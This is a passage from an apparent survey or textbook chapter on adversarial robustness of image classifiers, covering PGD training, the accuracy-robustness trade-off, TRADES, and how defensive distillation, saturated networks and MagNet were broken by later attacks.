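For a small network, ignoring the image and always making the same prediction can be the best available solution. Assigning each of ten labels a probability of 10% gives a loss of log 10, about 2.3, whatever the attacker does. A network too small to draw boundaries that keep the worst-case loss below 2.3 cannot improve on this. Larger networks did not end up making constant predictions, and their loss on adversarial examples fell as their size increased.

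On CIFAR-10 the team compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised accuracy under PGD by only 2.1 points but clean accuracy by 7.9. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and PGD training shrank from 13.3 points to 7.9. Capacity seems to have helped mainly by reducing the loss of clean accuracy that came with PGD training.

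Limited network capacity might also explain, as Kurakin and colleagues suspected, why their training failed on ImageNet, a much harder task. The fact that they mixed clean and adversarial images is a less likely cause. Zhang and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on a similar mixture of losses, and it kept 45.89% accuracy under 20-step PGD, close to the result of training on perturbed images alone.

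### Other norms and larger budgets

PGD training is designed to make a network robust within one budget in one norm. The MNIST network's accuracy falls quickly just outside that budget. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the network with many methods and kept the most successful attack for each image. Accuracy fell from 88% at ε = 0.3 to 50% at ε = 0.34.

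A fixed budget can therefore decide which defence looks better. Schott and colleagues built another defence, Binary ABS, which learns a separate model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. At ε = 0.3 it was less accurate than Mądry's network, at 77%, but its accuracy did not fall to 50% until ε = 0.44, and it would have ranked above Mądry's network in a test at ε = 0.35.

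In other norms, the MNIST network was hardly more robust than an undefended one, and sometimes less.

| Network | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | Any 12 pixels | Pixels needed to fool half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 8% | 19% | 9 |
| PGD-trained | 88% | 35% | 0% | 4 |

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 can change a few pixels by far more than any pixel changed in training. Turning two black pixels white, for example, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of only 1.41. The perturbations that the network resists can be much longer, with an ℓ2 length of 8.4 if every pixel changes by 0.3.

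These results contradict a claim in the original paper, where Mądry and colleagues attacked the same kind of network with ℓ2 PGD and reported good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. Gradient attacks also did poorly in Schott's tests, where the ℓ2 version of the basic iterative method left 88% accuracy at a budget of 1.5. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label and no gradients, left 37%. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The gap suggests that the network's gradients were misleading in ℓ2, although they had been fairly reliable in ℓ∞.

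Other simple changes also defeat the network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees, which alone caused less than 5% error. Mądry's network was 65% accurate on the rotated digits after a multi-step attack at ε = 0.3. Also flipping five random pixels brought its accuracy below 50%.

### Why MNIST is a special case

Mądry and colleagues looked inside their MNIST network and found that it had learned a simple trick. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter merely rescales the image, and the ReLU unit after it turns this into a threshold:

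$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a x - b)$$

A pixel value x below b/a gives zero, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect on the rest of the network. The gradient there is also zero, so it doesn't indicate that a large change to a dark pixel would cross the threshold. This probably explains why ℓ2 gradient attacks did so badly.

Thresholds suit MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 means that an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can change the rounded value of only that 6%, about 47 of the 784 pixels. The team added this rounding to an ordinary network without adversarial training, and its error under a white-box multi-step attack was at most 11.4%, which would put it level with Mądry's network.

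Rounding did worse in the broader tests by Schott and colleagues, where a network with rounded inputs kept 64% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under all attacks combined, compared with 88% for PGD training. Because rounding blocks gradients, they used some attacks that treat the rounding step as if it passed values through unchanged and others that need no gradients. The 11.4% error probably reflects a weaker attack, although the two networks also differed. Even so, a single line of preprocessing raises accuracy at ε = 0.3 from zero to 64%, so most of the robustness reported on MNIST needs no sophisticated defence.

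Thresholds alone do not make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues tried to build the learned features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image.

Thresholding can also make a network insensitive to changes that matter. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a network that thresholds its input resists nearly all changes of up to 0.5 per pixel. Changes within that limit can make people read a digit as a different one while leaving the thresholded image the same. The network then confidently gives the original label, which is now wrong.

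Pixels in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images take values across the whole range, so rounding them to black or white would destroy most of the picture. The 45.8% on CIFAR-10 is therefore a better guide to what PGD training achieves on photographs than the 89.3% on MNIST.

### Overfitting

Networks trained with PGD also tend to overfit, meaning they resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found significant gaps between training and test performance on two image datasets and tried to reduce them by adding dropout to existing robust training methods.

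More training images also improve robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) varied the number of training images for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and measured accuracy on unseen images under ℓ∞ attacks. With threshold filters added, the MNIST network needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The original network could have learned those filters itself if it had been trained on enough images.

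### The loss of clean accuracy

PGD training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%, so the model misclassified more than two and a half times as many ordinary images. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.8%. Researchers disagree about whether some loss of this kind is unavoidable or is caused by current training methods.

Undefended networks show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and fitted a curve to the most robust ones at each level of accuracy. On that curve, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a network falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show that accuracy is the cause.

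#### A case where the trade-off is provable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is 1 or −1, and each input has one fairly reliable feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

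Each weak feature is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature against the label. The average of these features then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without this attack, because a shift of 0.06 is far too small to turn 1 into −1.

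Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, clean accuracy of 99% limits accuracy under attack to 19%, and clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

The proof works because attacked inputs look exactly like natural inputs from the other class. After the attack, an input with label 1 usually has x₁ = 1 and weak features that point to −1. Natural inputs with label −1 look the same in the 5% of cases where x₁ is misleading. A highly accurate classifier has to answer −1 on most of these natural inputs, so it also answers −1 on the attacked inputs, which is wrong. Unlimited training data would not help, since the limit comes from the problem itself.

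In the same paper's experiments on real images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, because it acted like extra data. It lowered clean accuracy with the full training sets. This fits the theory, since a network with little data can't use weak features reliably anyway.

#### TRADES and the adjustable trade-off

Zhang and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts. The first is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The second is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

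$$L(f(x),y)\;+\;\frac1\lambda\,\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))$$

The second term compares the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images without using the true label, as in virtual adversarial training. In both methods, the gradient of this term is zero at the clean image, so the attack here starts from a slightly perturbed image and then takes PGD steps. The weight 1/λ sets how much robustness counts. The table shows the effect of this weight on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, at ε = 0.031.

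| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Giving up the first few points of clean accuracy made the network much more robust, but giving up more added little. Raising the weight from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised accuracy under attack by 1.0 point. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, clean accuracy varied by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights.

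A wide network trained using TRADES with a weight of 6 reached 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under 20-step PGD. Mądry's network reached 87.30% on clean images and 47.04% under the same attack. Gowal's attack later reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to about 53%, still well ahead of Mądry's. Zhang and colleagues also tested a network trained with Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty, which had 95.34% clean accuracy and 0% under attack.

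They support the idea of a trade-off with a toy example in which the correct label alternates between neighbouring strips of width ε. The perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can push any input into the next strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example is valid but has little bearing on photographs, where a change of 8/255 per pixel rarely changes the correct label.

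#### Replies

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* concludes that accurate and robust classifiers should exist, and that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods. In the four image datasets measured, images from different classes were well separated. If any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give every point within ε of an image that image's label without contradiction.

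Wide separation between known images of different classes does not show that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on new ones. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both, yet a finite sample from it is very well separated. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is fifty times the attacker's budget. However, nobody has shown that photographs resemble this artificial problem, and people do seem to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore the fragile features that networks use.

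*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 survey, records another reply to the claim that robustness and accuracy conflict, which is that some adversarial examples are realistic images the classifier should handle. Resisting those is part of ordinary accuracy, so the two goals can't conflict for them.

Other work tried to reduce the drop in clean accuracy directly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinary network to label extra images, then trains a robust network on both the original and extra images. On the extra images, the training loss pulls the robust network's predictions towards the ordinary network's, which should help it keep the ordinary network's accuracy. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that additional training images can widen the difference in clean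 accuracy between robust and ordinary models.

In practice, the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists a CIFAR-10 network trained with 20 million synthetic images that has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy is less than three points below that of the ordinary network from 2017, while Mądry's robust network was almost eight points below. Much of the original loss therefore came from too little data and imperfect training. The remaining gap could still have a cause like the one in Tsipras's example, especially since the network still fails on about a third of the test images under attack, and protecting those may lower clean accuracy further.

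## Defences that failed when other researchers attacked them

Several defences from these years lost almost all their reported robustness under later attacks, whereas PGD-trained networks lost only a few percentage points of accuracy under attack. Contractive networks, defensive distillation and saturated networks are all designed to make a classifier less sensitive to small input changes without training on adversarial examples. All three shrink the network's gradients around the training images. Small gradients can reflect real robustness, but they can also be a form of gradient masking.

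### Contractive networks

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first tried to clean adversarial images before classifying them. They attacked four small MNIST networks with a simplified version of Szegedy and colleagues' search for adversarial images, which fooled each network on more than 99% of test images. Blurring helped somewhat. With a wide blur, a convolutional network classified 56% of its adversarial images correctly, but its error on clean images rose from 0.9% to 4.0%.

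An autoencoder, a network that outputs an image the same size as its input, worked much better. Gu and Rigazio trained one to turn adversarial digits back into the originals while leaving clean digits unchanged. It reduced the convolutional network's error on adversarial images from 100% to 2.6%. It also cleaned images made against networks of other designs, with errors between 2.2% and 9.2% across all combinations. Even an autoencoder trained with only random noise reduced the errors to between 5% and 12%.

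Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together as one longer network. Backpropagation runs through both parts, so the attack needed no new technique. It succeeded again, with smaller changes than before. The table gives the average size of the change that fooled each network.

| MNIST network | Original | Autoencoder in front | Contractive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 units per layer | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
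| Fully connected, 200 units per layer | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

The paper defines these figures as mean squared changes per pixel, but their size suggests that they are the square roots of those means. If so, 0.084 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 2.4.

Adding the autoencoder front end cut the change needed to fool the convolutional network by 60%. Gu and Rigazio argued that the autoencoder added weaknesses of its own because it had learned to reproduce images without any information about the classification task. They concluded that all parts of the network have to learn robustness together.

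Their proposal, the deep contractive network, penalises the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. Computing all of those derivatives during training was too expensive, so they penalised each layer separately:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{j=1}^{H+1}\lambda_j\left\|\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\right\|$$

Here h₀ is the image, h_j is the output of layer j, H is the number of hidden layers, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared derivatives. Keeping every factor small limits the product but, as with the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound, is stricter than necessary. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that this restricts what the network can learn. Like other gradient penalties, and unlike the Parseval constraint, the penalty acts only at the training images.

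The penalty increased the change needed to fool a network by 8% to 27%, and raised clean error by up to half a percentage point. The search still fooled every network on every image. Adding noise during training achieved much of the same gain with less computation. For the network with 200 units per layer, the change needed rose from 0.087 to 0.095 with Gaussian noise added to the training images, to 0.099 with noise added at every layer, and to 0.102 with the penalty.

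Gu and Rigazio regarded adversarial examples as unavoidable and aimed only to make them more noticeable. They also attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it worked. Researchers who proposed the later defences in this section claimed more and tested their defences less rigorously.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation is a way to compress a large network by training a small one to imitate its predictions. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the two networks the same size and used the procedure to smooth the classifier instead. It relies on a temperature T in the softmax, the formula that converts scores z into probabilities:

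$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary networks use T = 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1.
3. Train a distilled network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities.
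4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the distilled network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues showed that the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the pixels contain a factor of 1/T, where T is the temperature. A high temperature should therefore make the network less sensitive to changes in the pixels, and they expected the trained weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. They called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

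Papernot et al. tested defensive distillation with JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, and let it alter up to 112 input values per image. They took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to get each image classified as each of the nine wrong labels. Distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.4 percentage points at any temperature they tried. They also wrote that the method "does not start an arms race", because they considered existing attacks approximately optimal against any network and saw no obvious way for an attacker who knew about the defence to exploit it.

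Two of their own measurements look suspicious in hindsight. On CIFAR-10, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. The calculations used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and become zero not far below that. On MNIST, the average share of pixels the attack had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But the attack stopped after changing 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.3%, so the higher figure probably reflects that limit more than the network's robustness.

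#### A softmax example

Suppose an ordinary network with two labels gives an image scores of 5 and 1. At T = 1, the probabilities are 98.2% and 1.8%. To produce the same probabilities at T = 100, a distilled network must give scores of 500 and 100.

When the temperature is set back to 1, the distilled network gives the wrong label a probability of about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for the wrong label and exactly 1 for the right one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is that label's probability, minus 1 if the label is the true one. For the right and wrong labels, this gives −0.018 and 0.018 in the ordinary network but 0 and 0 in the distilled one. Backpropagation multiplies by these values to compute the gradient for each pixel, so the distilled network's gradient is zero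 for every pixel.

The distilled network in this example is no more robust than the ordinary one, because multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which is highest. If a change to the image moves the ordinary network's scores to 2.9 for the correct label and 3.1 for the wrong one, the same change moves the distilled network's scores to 290 and 310, and both networks choose the wrong label.

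The example also shows the gap in the 1/T argument, which holds the scores fixed as the temperature rises, even though training changes them. Carlini and Wagner, who broke the defence in 2016, measured the average total size of the scores on MNIST as 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

Vanishing gradients may also explain another of Papernot and colleagues' results. They trained an MNIST network on fixed soft labels, with 0.9 for the right answer, instead of a teacher's probabilities, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They inferred that the teacher's probabilities carried useful extra information. A simpler explanation is that a target of 0.9 does not push the network to produce huge scores, so its gradients do not vanish.

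#### The first break and a reply

The first attack to break defensive distillation was a slightly modified version of JSMA. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the distilled network's scores by T before applying the softmax, and used the result only to compute gradients. In the example, this turns 500 and 100 back into 5 and 1. With two further minor changes, JSMA reached its target label on 96.4% of MNIST images at T = 100, changing 36 pixels on average.

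The same modified attack succeeded against an ordinary network on 86% of images, with 45 pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, so this does not mean that distillation made the network weaker.

That month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported further results in the method's favour. FGSM at ε = 0.3 fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 88.03% of test images, but fooled a network distilled at T = 100 on fewer than 1.5%. The report does not discuss the modified attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez later found that FGSM leaves an image unchanged when a distilled network's gradients round to zero. A low success rate was therefore to be expected whether or not the network was robust.

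Dividing the scores by T should also have made FGSM effective against distillation, but distillation still resisted it, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Papernot and colleagues later extended distillation to address its numerical instability.

#### The Carlini and Wagner attack

A repaired version of an old attack was enough to refute the original claim, but it left open how robust distilled networks were. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore designed attacks that look for the smallest successful change, in terms of ℓ2 length, largest change to any pixel, or number of pixels changed. The ℓ2 version minimises

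$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where t is the label the attacker wants. If the highest other score is 5 and the target's score is 1, then f is 4. It falls to zero when the target draws level. The constant κ is normally zero, and a larger value makes the search continue until the target leads by κ.

The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change to the image small and fooling the classifier. The attack tries 20 values of c by binary search, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, it writes each altered pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value. Clipping the pixels instead can leave the search stuck at a point where the gradient is zero.

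Using the scores z instead of the probabilities avoids the rounding problem, but Carlini and Wagner had a more general reason for it. They compared seven choices of f on undefended networks. Along the line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's score rises almost steadily, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the decision boundary. The average gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, and the search no longer keeps the change small.

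With scores, one value of c works for the whole path. The best score-based choice reached a random target label on every MNIST image. Three choices based directly on probabilities succeeded on between 44% and 55% of images, even though these networks had no defence.

The new attack also found smaller changes to the image than earlier attacks did. With the easiest wrong label as the target, its average ℓ2 change on ordinary networks was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool.

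All three versions of the attack succeeded on 100% of images against networks distilled at T = 100. The table compares the average changes needed to reach a random target label.

| Measure of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

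Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes needed to fool the network grew by about 80%. Even so, the ℓ∞ change was only 0.023, which is less than 6/255 and well within the usual budget of 8/255.

In the original tests of defensive distillation on MNIST, JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 25% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner reproduced that drop, then measured the average ℓ2 change their own attack needed at each temperature. The correlation between temperature and this average was −0.05. Raising the temperature made JSMA fail more often, but it did not force the stronger attack to make larger changes to the images.

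#### Transferring confident mistakes

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. Ordinary adversarial examples lie just across the decision boundary of the network they were made for, so another network with a slightly different boundary may still classify them correctly. Setting κ above zero produces examples that the attacker's network misclassifies by a wide margin, which makes them more likely to fool the distilled network too.

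"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily with κ, the attack's confidence parameter, and was close to 100% at κ = 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one also reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. Distillation thus offered some resistance to transfer, but an attacker could overcome it by raising κ.

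This check is useful for any defence because it works even when the defence blocks gradients completely. A larger κ generally requires larger changes to the image, so the tester also has to confirm that the changes stay within the budget.

### Saturated networks

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained artificial networks to imitate a property of biological neurons. A neuron's branches often behave like switches that are either well below or well above their threshold, so small disturbances have little effect. If adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, then a network of switches might avoid them.

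A unit is saturated when its input lies where its activation function is flat. The training loss includes a penalty on every unit that is not:

$$\lambda\sum_{l=1}^{D}\sum_{i}\varphi_c(h_i^l)$$

Here h is the input to unit i in layer l, D is the number of layers, and φ_c measures how far h is from the nearest flat region of the activation function. A ReLU is flat for all negative inputs, so φ_c is zero for those and equals h otherwise. A sigmoid, the function σ from logistic regression, is never perfectly flat, so the penalty uses its slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which is 0.25 at h = 0 and 0.018 at h = 4. Training worked only if λ started at zero and rose gradually.

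Nayebi and Ganguli attacked three kinds of MNIST network with FGSM at ε = 0.25. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Training | Fully connected, sigmoid | Fully connected, ReLU | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6%, 0% | 98.1%, 0.41% | 99.35%, 5.62% |
| On FGSM examples | 92.27%, 81.71% | 92.29%, 91.04% | 99.32%, 83.83% |
| Saturated | 97.01%, 94.43% | 95.24%, 94.59% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

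The saturated networks outperformed adversarially trained networks on the attack used to test adversarial training, even though they had not been trained on adversarial examples. The fully connected baselines may have been poorly tuned, since Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had kept more than 99% accuracy on clean images.

Nayebi and Ganguli tried stronger attacks. They ran gradient descent towards a chosen wrong label, and in one case 30 million steps failed to make the network classify a 3 as a 7. L-BFGS, run for 1,000 steps, also failed in most cases. It found only five adversarial images when started from the images that the saturated sigmoid network classified most confidently.

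These attacks had no limit on how much they could change an image, so they should always have succeeded. Their failures should have been a warning that the search was at fault.

#### Flat regions and heavy-tailed weights

The paper gives two explanations for the apparent robustness. One is that the network's output hardly changes over large regions. Nayebi and Ganguli moved step by step from an image of one digit to an image of another, and the saturated network's probabilities stayed constant for long stretches and then switched abruptly. They argued that a gradient-based attacker would struggle to cross these flat regions. Flat regions do make the attacker's search harder, but robustness depends only on how far the original image is from the point where the probabilities switch.

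The other explanation concerns the weights, most of which were close to zero while a few were very large. Consider a linear classifier that compares an image with two perpendicular patterns, w₁ and w₂. For an image equal to w₁, an ℓ∞ attack succeeds only if

$$\varepsilon>\frac{\|w_1\|_2^2}{\|w_2-w_1\|_1}$$

Concentrating the weight on a few inputs makes the denominator smaller. A weight pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 28 if it is spread evenly over 784 pixels, and 1 if it uses a single pixel. Nayebi and Ganguli drew weights from the distributions in their trained networks and found that the required ε, relative to the image's typical pixel value, could rise by up to 300%. This mechanism does not depend on misleading gradients, so it could provide some real protection, at least in a linear model.

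#### The reply from Tübingen

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own saturated networks and examined their gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left them unchanged. On the remaining images, it succeeded 62% of the time.

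The cause is again rounding. If a sigmoid unit receives an input of 40, its true output differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The 32-bit format rounds the output to exactly 1, so the computed slope σ(1 − σ) is zero.

Brendel and Bethge scaled down the inputs to the sigmoids, but only while computing the gradient. For example, dividing an input of 40 by 10 gives 4, where the sigmoid's output is 0.982 instead of 1 and its slope is 0.018. The unit is still close to saturated, but the slope is now large enough for the attacker to tell which way to push it. They computed an FGSM perturbation using the scaled inputs and applied it to the original saturated network. For the ReLU network, they scaled down the final scores instead, much as Carlini and Wagner had done to attack distillation.

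| Network | Clean accuracy | Plain FGSM | Stabilised FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

One gradient step reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 1.7%. Any protection from the heavy-tailed weights was too small to matter at this perturbation size, although the ReLU network's 8.4% does not rule out a slight effect.

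Brendel and Bethge acknowledged that, without access to the original code, they could not rule out differences between their networks and Nayebi and Ganguli's. They also did not test a convolutional network, the design with the highest reported accuracy. But their copies reproduced both the original robustness to plain FGSM and the unusual distributions of weights and activations, so the same explanation very likely applies to the originals.

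### Dense memories, bounded units and image cleaners

Dense associative memories have received less scrutiny. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, compared each MNIST digit with 2,000 learned patterns and raised the strength of each match to a power n. With a large n, the closest patterns dominate the decision. A network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the adversarial images made against networks with n = 2 or 3, which behave like ordinary ReLU networks. This was an easy test, because every image lay one step past the other network's decision boundary, and Carlini and Wagner had found that such examples transfer least well. Attacks computed on the n = 30 network itself fooled it about 99% of the time. Krotov and Hopfield argue that these images look like blends of two digits, so a person would hesitate too, but they show only sample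 pictures and report no measured distances. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) still lists the link between n and resistance to attack as future work.

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, capped each ReLU's output at 1 and trained on images with added Gaussian noise. They argued that the cap limits how much a perturbation can grow from layer to layer. They derived a bound on the change in the output that does not depend on the weights, but the bound is so loose that every output can move across its full range, so it does not rule out any mistakes. On MNIST, the relative size of the smallest successful FGSM change rose from 0.202 to 0.471. But in a transfer test on CIFAR-10, the defended network was less accurate on Carlini and Wagner examples than the undefended one (74.78% against 77.79%).

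Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, reimplemented the *Efficient Defenses* method, which trains on images with added Gaussian noise and caps the output of each ReLU. Their existing attack, unmodified, fooled the defended classifier on every image. The defence raised the average ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier from 2.04 to 2.58 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10, a much smaller increase than the FGSM results had suggested. Training with noise alone gave 2.66 and 0.66, so capping the ReLUs added little or nothing.

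*MagNet* (2017) combined autoencoders that clean an image with detectors that reject it if it looks abnormal. It reported more than 99% accuracy on examples from the Carlini and Wagner attack, but the attacker in that test did not take the defence into account. MagNet's designers assumed that a real attacker might know about the defence but not the weights of its autoencoders, which the defender would choose at random from a collection.

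Carlini and Wagner got around the secret weights by training 32 autoencoders of their own and searching for images that fooled all of them. These images fooled the real defence 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ2 change rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

APE-GAN, a similar cleaner, failed against an attack that included the cleaning step in its gradient calculation. The adversarial images were further from the originals after cleaning than before, with an average distance of 5.8 compared with 4.3. This fits well with Gu and Rigazio's 2014 explanation that a cleaning network is another network an attacker can fool.

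### What a re-attack can prove

An adversarial example is equally valid whether the attacker found it with a softened gradient, another network or a lucky guess. Brendel and Bethge could therefore use a deliberately inaccurate gradient without weakening their result.

The critics built their own copies of the saturated networks and the capped ReLU networks from published descriptions, so a defender can object that some detail differed and that the attacks might not work on the originals. Publishing code and weights, as Mądry and colleagues did with their challenges, removes that doubt.

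A 100% attack success rate is also hard to interpret without the size of the changes made to the images. Attacks on Gu and Rigazio's networks, the distilled networks and MagNet all succeeded at or close to that rate, but most of them needed somewhat larger changes than attacks on undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner put the increase at roughly 30% for each of the three defences they broke in 2017, and noted that PGD training achieves considerably more. These defences had some effect, but far too little to support the claims made for them.

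A failed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, however long it runs. One step with a better gradient found adversarial examples that thirty million steps of gradient descent had missed. Carlini and Wagner therefore advised anyone whose attack fails to find out why, and to look for a reason that it could not be adapted. If dividing the classifier's scores by a constant makes the attack work again, the defence had only made adversarial examples harder to find.

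## An audit of nine defences published at one conference

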